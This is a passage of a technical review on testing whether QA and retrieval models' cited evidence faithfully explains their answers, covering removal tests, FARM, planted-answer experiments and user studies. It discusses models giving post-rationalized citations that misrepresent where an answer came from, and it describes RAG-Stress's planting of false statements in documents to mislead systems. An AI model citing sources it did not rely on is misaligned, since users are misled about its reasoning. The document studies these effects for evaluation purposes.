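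They had expected the first figure to be near zero and the second to be higher. The second measures how often the cited passages are sufficient, and most answers failed that test. Some of the original citations may have been unfaithful, but some answers probably failed because the model's wording is unstable, since adding a single random passage had already made the phrase disappear 30% of the time. None of these runs left out all the passages, so they don't show which answers the model could give from memory.

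Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. This would also make removal tests easier to interpret. An answer attributed only to the model's memory should stay the same when a tester removes every document, so the tester could count it separately instead of as a failure.

### Changing the evidence and keeping the question

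Deswal (2026), in *EviScope*, tested whether models respond correctly to several changes in the evidence for the same question. The test uses 40 questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and gives each question four sets of documents:

- With the supporting passage, the model should answer and cite it.
- With the supporting passage and some unrelated ones, it should do the same.
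- With only unrelated passages, it should decline to answer.
- With the supporting passage and one that contradicts it, it should report the conflict.

For example, when the question asks for the year of the Sichuan earthquake, the supporting passage gives 2008 and the contradictory one gives 2010. Two people checked all 160 sets without knowing the intended labels, and their judgments matched almost all of those labels.

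Deswal tested three models with two prompts. The plain prompt asked for an answer from the documents but allowed the model to decline or report a conflict. The gated prompt also told the model to first classify the documents as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting. The table gives the percentage of the 40 questions that each model handled correctly.

| Model | Prompt | Declined without support | Reported the conflict | Correct on all four sets |
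|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | plain | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | gated | 20 | 90 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | plain | 100 | 70 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | gated | 90 | 22.5 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | plain | 100 | 95 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | gated | 100 | 95 | 87.5 |

With the plain prompt, no model answered any question without the supporting passage, though with only 40 questions the true rate of such answers could still be as high as about 9%. The two smaller models failed in other ways. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer with the right source for 82.5% of the questions when it had only the supporting passage, but it did so both with and without unrelated passages for only 57.5%. It also often answered as usual when a second passage contradicted the first.

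The gated prompt was meant to help, but it made both smaller models worse overall. Qwen2.5 7B declined to answer only eight of the 40 questions without support. In most of the other 32 cases, it reported a conflict that did not exist rather than answering from memory. A removal test would correctly count this as a changed answer, while a test that looked only for refusals would count it as a failure to notice the missing evidence. This is another reason to record what an answer changed to.

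The refusals are weaker evidence against answering from memory than they seem. Some of the questions concern well-known facts, such as the year of the Sichuan earthquake, and the models may well be able to answer them without the documents. They probably declined because the prompt instructed them to answer from the documents. The change from "2008" to a refusal shows that whether the model answered depended on the supporting passage, but the year itself may still have come from memory. A model that retrieves an answer from memory, searches for a passage that agrees with it, and declines if it finds none would get a perfect score on this part of the test, even though its citations would be post-rationalized.

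Allowing refusals therefore prevents lucky guesses from hiding dependence on the facts, but it can make a remembered answer look as though it came from the text. To check for this, a tester can ask the same question without documents and tell the model to give its best answer. If it replies "2008", it could have answered from memory.

### Withholding answers that do not change

If answers that stay the same when the facts are removed are less reliable, a system could use the test to decide which answers to show. EVICT, which Varun Kotte introduced in 2026, does this for questions about images of documents. It masks the region a model cites and withholds the answer if the answer stays the same.

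The method assumes that a model is more likely to be wrong when it doesn't need its evidence. According to Yuan and colleagues, Kotte found that this assumption does not hold for charts. Most of the chart answers that stayed the same after masking were correct, so Kotte advises against using the test on charts. Kotte also lists duplicated evidence as a cause of false alarms.

The result on charts has several possible explanations, each of which would let a model answer correctly without the masked number. Masking the number printed on a bar leaves the bar's height visible, so a model can estimate the value from it. The title or legend may also contain the answer, or the model may have learned the statistic in training.

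The accuracy of the answers that stay the same when the facts are masked matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 of which are correct, and 40 of the 100 stay the same after masking.

| Correct among the 40 that survive | Correct among the 60 that change | Accuracy of the answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (40%) | 54 | 90% |
| 28 (70%) | 42 | 70% |
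| 32 (80%) | 38 | 63% |

In the first row, withholding the surviving answers raises accuracy from 70% to 90%. In the second, it removes 40 answers without improving accuracy. In the last, which resembles the finding on charts, the withheld answers are more accurate than the ones the system shows. Before using such a filter, a developer should measure the accuracy of the surviving answers on the kind of question the filter will be used on.

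Wrong answers can also depend on the evidence, and the filter would let these through. *CARE-3D* (2026) reports on a model that answers questions about three-dimensional scenes using evidence from software tools. Of 317 wrong answers it gave before its final training, 103 stayed the same when the evidence was masked. A filter like EVICT's would have withheld those 103 but shown the other 214, about two-thirds of the errors. In those 214 cases the model used the evidence but misread it, combined it wrongly or received the wrong evidence.

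### What an unchanged answer means

If the answer stays the same when the tester removes the cited facts, the model did not need them, given whatever else was available, but it may still have used them when they were there. Comparing the result with a run without context narrows down the possible reasons. The table assumes that the model must give its best answer in every run and that the tester has already removed any copies of the facts.

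| Answer without the cited facts | Answer with no context | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | same as the original | The model can remember or guess the answer, so the test cannot show whether it used the cited facts. |
| unchanged | different | Something else in the context was enough, such as an uncited fact or a surface cue, or the model guessed correctly. |
| changed | same as the original | The model may know the answer, but the remaining text leads it to a different one. |
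| changed | different | The answer probably depended on the cited facts. |

Only the second row gives a reason to suspect the explanation, and even there the tester should rule out a lucky guess. Answers in the first row are best left out of c_rel and reported as a separate share. Counting them as unfaithful would penalize a model for what it already knows, and the test gives no evidence for counting them as faithful. Finding out whether they are faithful requires a different experiment, such as replacing the fact with a false one and checking whether the answer changes to match.

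An answer can stay the same when the cited facts are removed and still be correct. A remembered answer to a question about a capital city is usually right, and a guess between "yes" and "no" is right about half the time. If the cited sentence supports the answer, a reader can still use it to check the answer, even if the model never relied on it. The risk comes when the document and the model's memory differ. For example, if a company corrects a price in its documentation, a model that answers from memory will still give the old price and may cite the corrected page for it.

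## When deletion itself changes the answer

A removal test can also produce the opposite error, in which the answer changes after a deletion even though the model had not relied on the deleted fact. If the model cited that fact, c_rel rises and the explanation looks more faithful than it is. If the model did not cite it, c_irr rises and the fact looks like a silent one.

### How a deletion affects the rest of the text

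Deleting a sentence can leave a pronoun without its referent. Suppose an article reads: "Yorke's younger brother Andy is also a musician. Yorke studied in Exeter. He was born on 7 October 1968." Without the sentence about Exeter, "he" seems to mean Andy, and a model asked for Thom Yorke's birthday may decline to answer or give another date, even though the answer doesn't depend on where Yorke studied. In HotpotQA, the tester leaves the article titles in place, which reduces this risk. In other documents, the tester can replace pronouns with names before the test.

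There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) removed single sentences from fiction and TED talk transcripts, then measured how much harder the later text became to predict. After adjusting for distance, the first one or two sentences of the fiction passages mattered slightly more than the others. This fits the idea that openings introduce people whom later sentences mention only by pronoun. But the extra effect was about a tenth of an average sentence's effect, and it did not appear in the talks. The experiment also did not involve answering questions.

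A deletion also moves everything after it to a new position. To see whether this matters, *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) compared deleting a word with suppressing it in place, which erases the model's stored representation of the word but leaves the other words where they were. Over a set of school mathematics questions, the two methods selected the same word 90.3% of the time for Qwen-3.5-4B and 92.0% for Gemma-3-12B. The shift in position rarely changed which word was selected, but deleting a whole sentence moves the later text much further than deleting one word.

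The answer can also change because the shortened text is unlike anything in the model's training data, which makes the response partly arbitrary. And a language model that chooses its words with some randomness can give a different answer even when the text has not changed.

### Text unlike the training data

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found early evidence that models respond strangely to shortened text. They repeatedly removed the least important word from SQuAD questions for as long as the model's answer stayed the same, leaving the accompanying paragraphs intact. The questions shrank to an average of 2.27 words. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", yet the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Crowd workers had an answer F1 of 80.6 on the original questions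 and 31.7 on the shortened ones.

Here the unnatural input left the answer unchanged when it should have changed. In another example, the question asked where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph named both teams' practice grounds. Deleting "Broncos" made the question unanswerable, but the model's answer and confidence stayed nearly the same. Feng and colleagues argue that single removal works properly in this case because it shows that the model ignored the team's name. They attribute the problem to the model, which had never learned to be uncertain about nonsense. After training to be less confident on shortened questions, the model needed more of the question to keep the same answer, an average of 4.97 words, and was no less accurate on normal questions.

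*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why unfamiliar inputs undermine removal tests. Suppose a developer trains a model to judge whether single words are positive or negative, and a tester then replaces the word with a mask symbol. The training data never contained this symbol alone, so the model's response to it depends largely on the model's random starting weights and on other training settings. The test still correctly detects that the output changed, but a change that depends on the starting weights does not show what the model learned to treat as evidence, which is what people expect to learn from the test.

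They measured the problem with two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, training ten copies of each on each of two classification tasks. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in five ways and compared how much accuracy fell. Each method removed the same words, so any difference came from the method. Accuracy fell least when they hid words from the model's attention or replaced them with a mask symbol. With RoBERTa on film reviews, deleting words outright lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than hiding them. With BERT on the same reviews, replacing words with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask symbol.

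To fix this, they added a copy of every training example with at least half the words missing and the same correct label. Accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points on shortened inputs and fell by an average of 0.7 points on intact ones. The methods of removal also became almost equivalent.

Retraining the model to answer from fragments also lowered the scores of explanations. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the comprehensiveness of the explanations found by one search method fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make high scores easier to reach. That probably explains part of the drop, but the retrained model may also depend less on any one part of the text. A tester usually wants to know about the model people use, not a retrained version of it.

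These models are now old, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, argue that models trained to predict the next word also handle shortened text poorly. They propose testing them with fluent rewritten text instead of text with gaps. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much it matters whether words are deleted or replaced, using seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other examples. They then did the same with 50 random sets of words and counted how many of these sets the explanation's words beat at preserving the model's prediction.

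When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, the explanation beat 86.4% of the random sets under deletion but only 42.6% under replacement. On long film reviews, replacement gave the higher figure, 91.8% compared with 71.3% under deletion. For a Qwen 2.5 model on the sentence task, both methods gave about 77%. Basu and Chakraborty require at least 55% for positive evidence, and changing the method moved five of the 28 combinations of model and task across that threshold.

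A fact-removal test should be less sensitive than this experiment. Deleting four of 41 sentences leaves about 90% of the text and keeps each remaining sentence intact, whereas the experiment removed or replaced 80% of the words and left fragments.

### Deleting, blanking and replacing

A tester can remove a fact without shortening the text. The table compares four ways to do this, using a sentence that gives Thom Yorke's birthday.

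| Method | What it tests | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence | Does the model give the same answer from the shortened text? | Later text moves, and pronouns may lose their referents |
| Blank it out in place | Does it give the same answer when the information is hidden but nothing moves? | The gap is unusual and may itself prompt a refusal |
| Replace it with an unrelated sentence of equal length | Does it give the same answer from normal-looking text without this information? | The new sentence may distract the model or offer another candidate answer |
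| Replace it with a sentence giving another birthday | Does the answer follow what the sentence states? | The model may prefer its memory or another copy of the fact |

The effect of blanking depends on the model. BERT learned to fill in masked words during its original training, which is probably why the mask symbol did it little harm. Basu and Chakraborty did not use masking on newer language models because it makes the models' output degenerate. Suppressing the stored representations avoids inserting a symbol but requires access to the model's internals.

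Replacing a fact with an unrelated sentence of equal length keeps the rest of the text in position and looking normal. However, if the replacement for Yorke's birthday gives someone else's birthday, the model may copy that date, and the result would reflect both the removed fact and the added one. The tester should therefore choose a sentence without a date. Basu and Chakraborty similarly excluded replacement words that pointed to a particular label. The choice between deletion and replacement may matter less for whole passages, since *CUE-R* found almost the same accuracy after deleting a passage as after replacing it with an unsupportive one on a related topic.

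The first three methods test whether the model can give its answer without the sentence, and none of them rules out an answer from memory. Replacing the sentence with one that supports a different answer tests a more specific prediction, that a model relying on the sentence will give the new answer. If the text now gives the date as 7 October 1971 and the model returns that date, it almost certainly took the date from the text.

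### Planting a different answer

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, tested this fourth method on fifteen systems in October 2026. They changed one statement in the documents so that it supported a chosen wrong answer of the same type, and left the question and the other documents unchanged. Among the questions that each system had answered correctly without documents, they counted how often it now gave the planted answer. They call this share the misleading rate.

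Each system received two versions of the instructions. The strict version told the system to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. The soft version let it rely on its own knowledge instead when the documents contradicted well-known facts. The table gives the misleading rate on HotpotQA for four of the systems, averaged over three positions of the answer within the edited passage.

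| System | Strict instructions | Soft instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 21.2% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.3% | 28.3% |
| Search-R1 (trained to use a search engine) | 52.9% | 44.8% |

In one case from a smaller experiment, Llama-3-8B answered "Tomb Raider" both without documents and with the original passage. When the passage supported "Uncharted" instead, the model kept its answer under the soft instructions but switched under the strict ones. Averaged over all fifteen systems, strict instructions raised the misleading rate by 10.9 to 13.5 points on the three main datasets. Testers who want to know how a working system uses its documents should therefore use that system's own instructions.

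The position of the planted answer also mattered. Under strict instructions on HotpotQA, the average misleading rate was 41.3% with the planted answer near the end of the passage, 35.8% near the beginning and 32.8% in the middle, though not every system followed this order. A closer check of two models under strict instructions confirmed that the end had more influence than the beginning or the middle, but found no clear difference between the beginning and the middle. This effect of position is a reason to keep a replacement where the original was.

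GPT-5.6 had a misleading rate of 21%, but it may still have used the documents in the other 79% of cases. The edit changes only one statement, so another passage may still support the original answer. The model's memory always supports it, because the rate covers only questions the model could answer without the documents. In the smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues made sure that no other passage contained the original or the planted answer. Llama-3-8B then gave the planted answer 64.5% of the time under strict instructions, compared with about 38% for the same dataset in the main experiment. Copies of the right answer left in the main experiment's passages may explain part of the difference, but the experiments also used different questions and edits.

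A high rate shows that the model follows the sentence when the sentence contradicts its memory. But the two agreed in the original text, so the answer there could have come from either.

Planting a wrong answer helps because side effects are unlikely to produce that particular answer. With the original passages, the two models in the smaller experiment gave the wrong answer chosen for the question in at most 0.3% of cases. A deletion test counts any different answer as a change, including one caused by a side effect.

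Replacement sentences have to be written carefully. Two annotators independently checked each of 1,000 edited passages, and a third settled disagreements. The edit supported the planted answer in 94.6% of passages, kept the relation that the question asked about in 94.1%, read fluently in 94.7% and left no trace of the original answer in 97.1%. Only 88.1% met all four criteria, and the share was lowest for HotpotQA, at 86.0%. Excluding the faulty edits raised the average gap between strict and soft instructions only from 12.3 to 12.8 points, so they hardly affected that comparison, but they matter more to a tester judging a single explanation.

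### Rerunning the unchanged input

Let r be the share of answers that differ between two runs on the full context. If chance affects all answers equally, and c is the share that changed after a removal, the share that the removal itself changed is:

(c − r) / (1 − r)

Subtracting r alone would remove too much, because chance adds to the count only when the removal has not already changed the answer. The table applies the formula to an invented model with r = 0.2.

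| | Measured | Corrected for rerun noise |
|---|---|---|
| c_rel | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| c_irr | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| FARM | 0.29 | 0.19 |

A third of the measured FARM was noise. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of r, which has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points if the tester reruns only 100 questions. It also assumes that answers are equally stable with and without the deleted facts, but a model's answers may well vary more when it has less evidence. Running the model several times on each version of the context would show whether they do.

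Zhou and colleagues ran six systems with five random seeds each, and the standard deviation of the misleading rate was at most 1.6 points. Individual answers may still have switched in both directions with little effect on the average, so a stable average can't replace comparing answers question by question.

### Removing other facts, or changing nothing that matters

To check whether deleting text changes the answer by itself, the tester needs to delete something that should not matter. Rerunning the same input cannot show this. Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this check in *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, using questions that combine a table with Wikipedia passages and running each version of the context three times. Answers were correct 14.7% of the time when the key passage was missing and 96.0% of the time when an irrelevant passage of similar length was missing instead.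 The latter result was not clearly different from the result with the full context.

This is good evidence that the drop came from losing the information, and that removing a passage did little harm in itself. The size of the drop is not typical, because Vohra and colleagues chose questions that the models had answered correctly with the key passage and incorrectly without it. They also counted correct answers, so answers that became correct could have offset others that became incorrect.

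A single control deletion can be misleading. In *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), a Llama model had to report an inspection label or answer "UNKNOWN". It was right in 146 of 240 cases with the full text, and in 163 and 149 cases when a mask covered 31 tokens in the middle or at the end of a note, respectively. When the mask covered the first 31 tokens, it was right in only eight. A tester who tried only one of these masks would have concluded either that masking 31 tokens was harmless or that it prevented nearly all correct answers. The masked stretches differed in wording as well as position, so either could explain the result.

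Deleting several random sets of facts and averaging the results is better than relying on one set, which may include facts the model used. If the model used two sentences from a 41-sentence context, a random pair will include at least one of them about 10% of the time. Drawing only from the uncited sentences avoids this, except when the model used facts it didn't cite (silent facts). Redundancy can distort a random control in the opposite direction. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), which deletes examples from language puzzles, warns that deleting a random example may have no effect because the others contain the same information.

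Random controls can overturn a favorable result. Basu and Chakraborty compared their method with ERASER's comprehensiveness in 120 tests on the written reasoning of ten large models. The two measures gave different verdicts in 53 tests, and only comprehensiveness was favorable in 49 of those. Removing any part of the reasoning tended to harm the output, so a large drop in confidence did not show that the right part had been identified in the explanation. The exact counts depend on the cut-offs they chose for the two measures.

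A third control is an edit that leaves the content unchanged. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* used image-editing software to remove objects from 500 pictures, then ran the originals through the same software with instructions to preserve everything. When Qwen3.5-9B answered before explaining, removing an object changed 9.4% of its answers and the control edit changed 3.6%. When it reasoned first, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. More than half of the 13.8% might therefore be unrelated to the missing object. Using the control edit's rate as r in the formula above gives about 6% in both cases, so the apparent difference between the two ways of answering disappears.

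For text, the tester could reword a sentence without changing its meaning, or swap two unrelated paragraphs. Neither edit removes information, so if answers change more often than they do when the model is rerun on the original text, the difference shows how sensitive the model is to wording or order.

### c_irr as a partial baseline

FARM already includes a control of sorts in c_irr, which was 0.05 in the invented example after correction for rerun noise. If side effects caused all of the changes it counts, and deleting cited facts has the same side effects, the cited facts themselves changed this share of answers:

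(0.20 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.16

The measured shares give the same figure in one step, (0.36 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.16, because c_irr already includes the rerun noise. Subtracting the noise again when c_irr is the baseline would count it twice.

If silent facts caused the changes in c_irr instead, there were no side effects to subtract, and the figure is 0.20. The rerun helps narrow the range but can't separate silent facts from side effects.

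Deleting cited facts may also do a different amount of damage to the text than deleting uncited ones. With k = 4, the tester often deletes more uncited facts than cited ones, which biases the baseline c_irr upward. But most uncited facts in HotpotQA come from unrelated articles, where a broken pronoun does not affect the answer, and this biases c_irr downward. A closer match would delete the same number of uncited sentences as cited ones, from the same paragraphs, choosing sentences of similar length that do not contain the answer.

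## Whether the score predicts how well people judge answers

People who use a question-answering system see only an answer and an explanation, and have to decide whether to believe the answer. If FARM measures something that matters to them, they should make fewer mistakes in this decision with models that score higher. Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect in a 2020 user study. Their larger 2022 study compared other automatic scores with people's ratings but did not include FARM.

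### The 2020 user study

The study had 40 participants and four conditions. Three conditions used models: the improved baseline (Qi-2019), the regularized model, and Select and Forget. The fourth showed the annotators' answers and supporting facts, as an upper bound. Schuff and colleagues left out the model with the highest FARM(4), which combines the regularizer with Select and Forget.

Schuff and colleagues drew 25 questions at random from HotpotQA's development set. Each participant saw all 25 in random order, with answers and explanations from only one condition, and judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers discarded responses where participants said they had already known the answer, and responses that took less than 15 seconds or more than five minutes. This removed 12.1% of the data and left about 880 judgments, or 220 per condition if the groups were equal.

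The table shows results for the three models. The first three rows give changes from the improved baseline, in percentage points of all judgments. Overestimation is the share of answers that participants accepted minus the share that were correct.

| Measure | Improved baseline | Regularized model | Select and Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | – | +10.79 | +9.17 |
| Wrong answers accepted | – | −6.43 | −9.25 |
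| Right answers rejected | – | −4.36 | +0.08 |
| Overestimation | 2.93 | 0.87 | −6.40 |

The third row follows from the two above it, because every mistake is either a wrong answer accepted or a right answer rejected. The overestimation figures confirm the third row, since overestimation is the share of wrong acceptances minus the share of wrong rejections.

Participants therefore judged answers better with both new models. With the regularized model, they accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones. With Select and Forget, the whole gain came from accepting fewer wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer is the more dangerous mistake in a field such as medicine. General suspicion of the model would not explain this gain, because suspicious participants would also have rejected many more right answers.

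The number of wrong answers in each condition might explain part of the difference. Participants could accept a wrong answer only if the model gave one, and each of the 25 questions accounts for four percentage points. If Select and Forget answered two more questions correctly than the baseline, that alone could have lowered the rate of accepted wrong answers by up to eight points. Over the whole development set, Select and Forget gave exactly the right answer less often than the baseline (46.1% versus 49.5%), but a sample of 25 could easily differ. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that better answers can also reduce overestimation.

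The differences are also imprecise. If three-quarters of the judgments were correct and all were independent, the difference between two conditions would have a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because each condition had only about ten people and judgments by the same person are not independent. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons. The regularized model's gain could also be due to its longer explanations, which include more sentences than the baseline's and so give people more to check an answer against.

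### Rankings of three models

Schuff and colleagues then asked which automatic scores would have led a developer to choose the model that people did best with. They ranked the models by each automatic score and by each of ten human measures, including correct judgments, wrong acceptances and completion time. They recorded a relation whenever the two orders were identical or exactly reversed. A relation was desirable if choosing the model with the better automatic score would also improve the human measure. For example, the relation between answer-F1 and wrong acceptances was undesirable, because models with higher answer-F1 had more wrong acceptances.

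FARM and LocA had only desirable relations, while each of the three F1 scores had at least one undesirable relation. Schuff and colleagues concluded that FARM and LocA predict user behavior better than the standard scores. This evidence is weaker than it seems because three models can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated rankings have a one in three chance of being identical or exactly reversed.

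Schuff later wrote that this analysis covered all four conditions, which would have lowered the chance to one in twelve, but the published results fit only three. The annotations have an answer-F1 of 100 and no wrong acceptances, so answer-F1 and wrong acceptances would no longer have matched if the analysis had included them. The annotations also cannot have a FARM score, because they don't come from a model that could be run again after a deletion.

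The table below shows all six orders, with examples of scores that produced each one and the number of relations they had.

| Order, highest score first | Scores with this order | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized, Select and Forget, baseline | FARM(1), supporting-fact recall | 5 | 0 |
| Select and Forget, regularized, baseline | FARM(4), LocA | 3 | 0 |
| Select and Forget, baseline, regularized | Supporting-fact F1 | 1 | 1 |
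| Regularized, baseline, Select and Forget | Answer exact match | 1 | 1 |
| Baseline, regularized, Select and Forget | Answer-F1 | 0 | 3 |
| Baseline, Select and Forget, regularized | Joint-F1 | 0 | 5 |

A score has only desirable relations if it ranks the baseline last of the three models, and at least one undesirable relation otherwise, so a random ranking would have had a one-in-three chance of passing this test. FARM and LocA were also likely to rank the baseline last because they measure coupling, which Schuff and colleagues had built the other two models to improve.

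Supporting-fact recall, a standard score, also passed the test. It had only desirable relations and ranked the models in the same order as FARM(1), though it put the baseline last by just 0.19 points. A model could reach perfect recall by citing its whole context, so passing this test does not make a score a good guide.

Some of the undesirable relations depend on equally small differences. Supporting-fact F1 has one because the rate at which participants wrongly rejected answers was 0.08 percentage points higher for Select and Forget than for the baseline. With about 220 judgments per condition, one judgment changes the rate by about 0.45 points. The baseline scores 0.20 points higher than the regularized model on answer-F1 but 0.19 points lower on exact match, which counts only answers identical to the annotation.

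The ranking by overestimation is also questionable because it treats the lowest value as the best, which puts Select and Forget first at −6.40. If people should neither overestimate nor underestimate a model, the value closest to zero is best, so the regularized model comes first at 0.87 and Select and Forget comes last. Schuff and colleagues argue that underestimation can be preferable where mistakes have serious consequences, but this depends on how the model is used. Select and Forget also had the best FARM(4) score, although participants judged the regularized model's answers correctly slightly more often.

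### Correlations between the scores

The paper's appendix also reports Pearson correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two sets of values follow a straight line. It lists correlations with FARM(4) of 1.00 for overestimation and 0.87 for wrong acceptances. These would mean that models with a higher FARM misled people more easily, which contradicts the main text. Swapping the FARM values of the baseline and Select and Forget reproduces both figures, so the values were probably swapped by mistake. The table gives the correlations recalculated from the published scores and results.

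| Score | Correct judgments | Wrong acceptances | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARM(4) | 0.93 | −1.00 | −0.82 |
| LocA | 0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 |
| Joint-F1 | −0.97 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

The corrected figures support the paper's argument, and the contrast with joint-F1 is large. But each correlation is based on only three points, which often lie close to a line by chance. If two measures are unrelated and normally distributed, three points give a correlation of at least 0.93, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. They give a correlation as strong as the one between FARM(4) and wrong acceptances about 5% of the time, but the appendix compares 19 automatic scores with ten human measures, so a few correlations that strong would be expected by chance.

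Besides their coupling, the three models differ in the length of their explanations, how well those explanations match the annotations, and the accuracy of their answers. The study is reasonable evidence that people can judge some models' answers better than others' and that joint-F1 can favor the wrong model, but much weaker evidence that FARM predicts which models' answers people will judge better.

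### The leaderboard follow-up

For their 2022 paper, Schuff and colleagues obtained the outputs of ten systems submitted to the HotpotQA leaderboard. They added five synthetic systems made from the annotations, such as one that gave correct answers with random sentences as explanations. They recruited 75 crowdworkers in the United States, five for each system, and gave each worker 25 questions from a pool of 100.

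The workers rated whether each answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide this (utility), and whether it helped them understand how the model had reached its answer (consistency). At the end they rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required. Unlike the 2020 study's analysis, this one focused on these ratings rather than on how often people's judgments were right. People's ratings don't always match their performance. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2020) in which people preferred one of two decision-support systems but performed better with the other.

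Schuff and colleagues found that most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank every pair of cases in the same order and −1 if they rank every pair in the opposite order. Schuff's thesis gives the individual values, some of which appear below.

| Automatic score | Utility | Consistency | Usability | Answer correctness |
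|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-F1 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LocA | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Supporting-fact F1 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Answer-F1 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Number of cited sentences | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.15 |

Joint-F1 agreed better with all four ratings than LocA did. This is the opposite of what the 2020 study suggested, although the two studies measured different things. Joint-F1 also agreed better with the ratings than either answer-F1 or supporting-fact F1 did, perhaps because people rate a system highly when both its answers and its explanations are good.

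A second analysis was more favorable to LocA. Schuff and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 20 scores and ratings to find a few underlying patterns that could account for the correlations among them. They found four. LocA, joint precision and joint recall belonged to the same pattern as the ratings of utility, consistency and usability, while joint-F1 belonged to another with the supporting-fact scores. They took this as a sign that LocA, joint precision and joint recall may capture perceived explanation quality better than joint-F1.

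The direct correlations make that conclusion hard to accept, since they were almost equally strong for LocA (0.56) and joint-F1 (0.55). The published results list each measure under only one pattern, and joint-F1 may have only narrowly missed the group with the human ratings, because it is calculated from precision and recall, which both fell into that group.

S2G-large has a doubtful LocA of 0.12, but the workers who saw its explanations rated them 6.1 out of 7 for both utility and consistency. If its true LocA was much higher, the correlations understate how well LocA agrees with people.

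The ratings were noisy. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, workers reached 0.42 for answer correctness, 0.33 for consistency and 0.30 for utility. Seven submitted systems received higher usability ratings than the annotators' own answers and explanations. Schuff and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch between people's actual needs and the needs assumed in the dataset, but with only five workers per system, chance is another plausible explanation.

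The follow-up also found that joint-F1's correlation with the ratings fell from moderate for systems submitted in 2019 to weak or negative for those submitted in 2021. Schuff and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start to aim for it, and recommend rechecking any automatic score against human ratings from time to time. Ten systems over three years are too few to establish a trend, but FARM could also become less informative if developers began to compete on it.

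The follow-up did not include FARM because the researchers could not run the systems again on shortened contexts. They had each system's answers and explanations, which were enough to calculate LocA and the F1 scores. To calculate FARM, a tester must be able to choose the text the model reads, but does not need the model's weights. A language model available through an API usually allows this. A finished product that retrieves its own documents may not, because the tester cannot delete a sentence from them.

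The evidence linking FARM to human judgment still comes from only three models and one small study. Testing more models would help, as would analyzing individual questions. Researchers could check whether people judge answers more or less accurately when those answers change after the cited facts are removed. With 25 questions and three models, they would have 75 answers to compare instead of three averages.

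### Useful explanations and faithful ones

Neither study tested whether the explanations were faithful. Schuff and colleagues (2022) use a thought experiment to show how faithfulness differs from the qualities people can perceive. Suppose an explanation convinces the user and accurately describes how a system reached its answer. If someone replaces the system with one that gives the same answer for different reasons, but keeps the explanation, the user sees no change and finds the explanation just as convincing, even though it is no longer faithful.

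In such a study, participants would respond the same way to both systems, so we could not tell from their judgments which explanation was faithful. A removal test might help us tell, because the same deletion could affect the two systems differently.

The synthetic systems show that an explanation can be useful even when it is unrelated to how the system produced its answer. The table gives the workers' average ratings, with utility and consistency out of 7 and usability out of 100.

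| Answers | Sentences given as explanation | Utility | Consistency | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated | Annotated | 6.2 | 6.1 | 83.3 |
| Annotated | Whole context | 5.6 | 5.0 | 85.8 |
| Random | Annotated | 5.4 | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| Annotated | Random | 2.4 | 2.3 | 15.8 |

The random answers in the third row did not depend on the sentences shown with them. The workers could tell that the sentences did not explain the answers, and rated consistency at 2.1. But they rated utility at 5.4, not far below the 6.2 for the annotations, presumably because they could tell from the sentences that the answers were wrong.

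A model can get a high FARM while citing its whole context, so a high score does not guarantee that an explanation is useful either. In the follow-up, workers who received the whole context with each correct answer averaged 75 seconds per question, compared with 41 for those who received only the annotated sentences. Workers also rated the whole-context explanations lower for utility and consistency.
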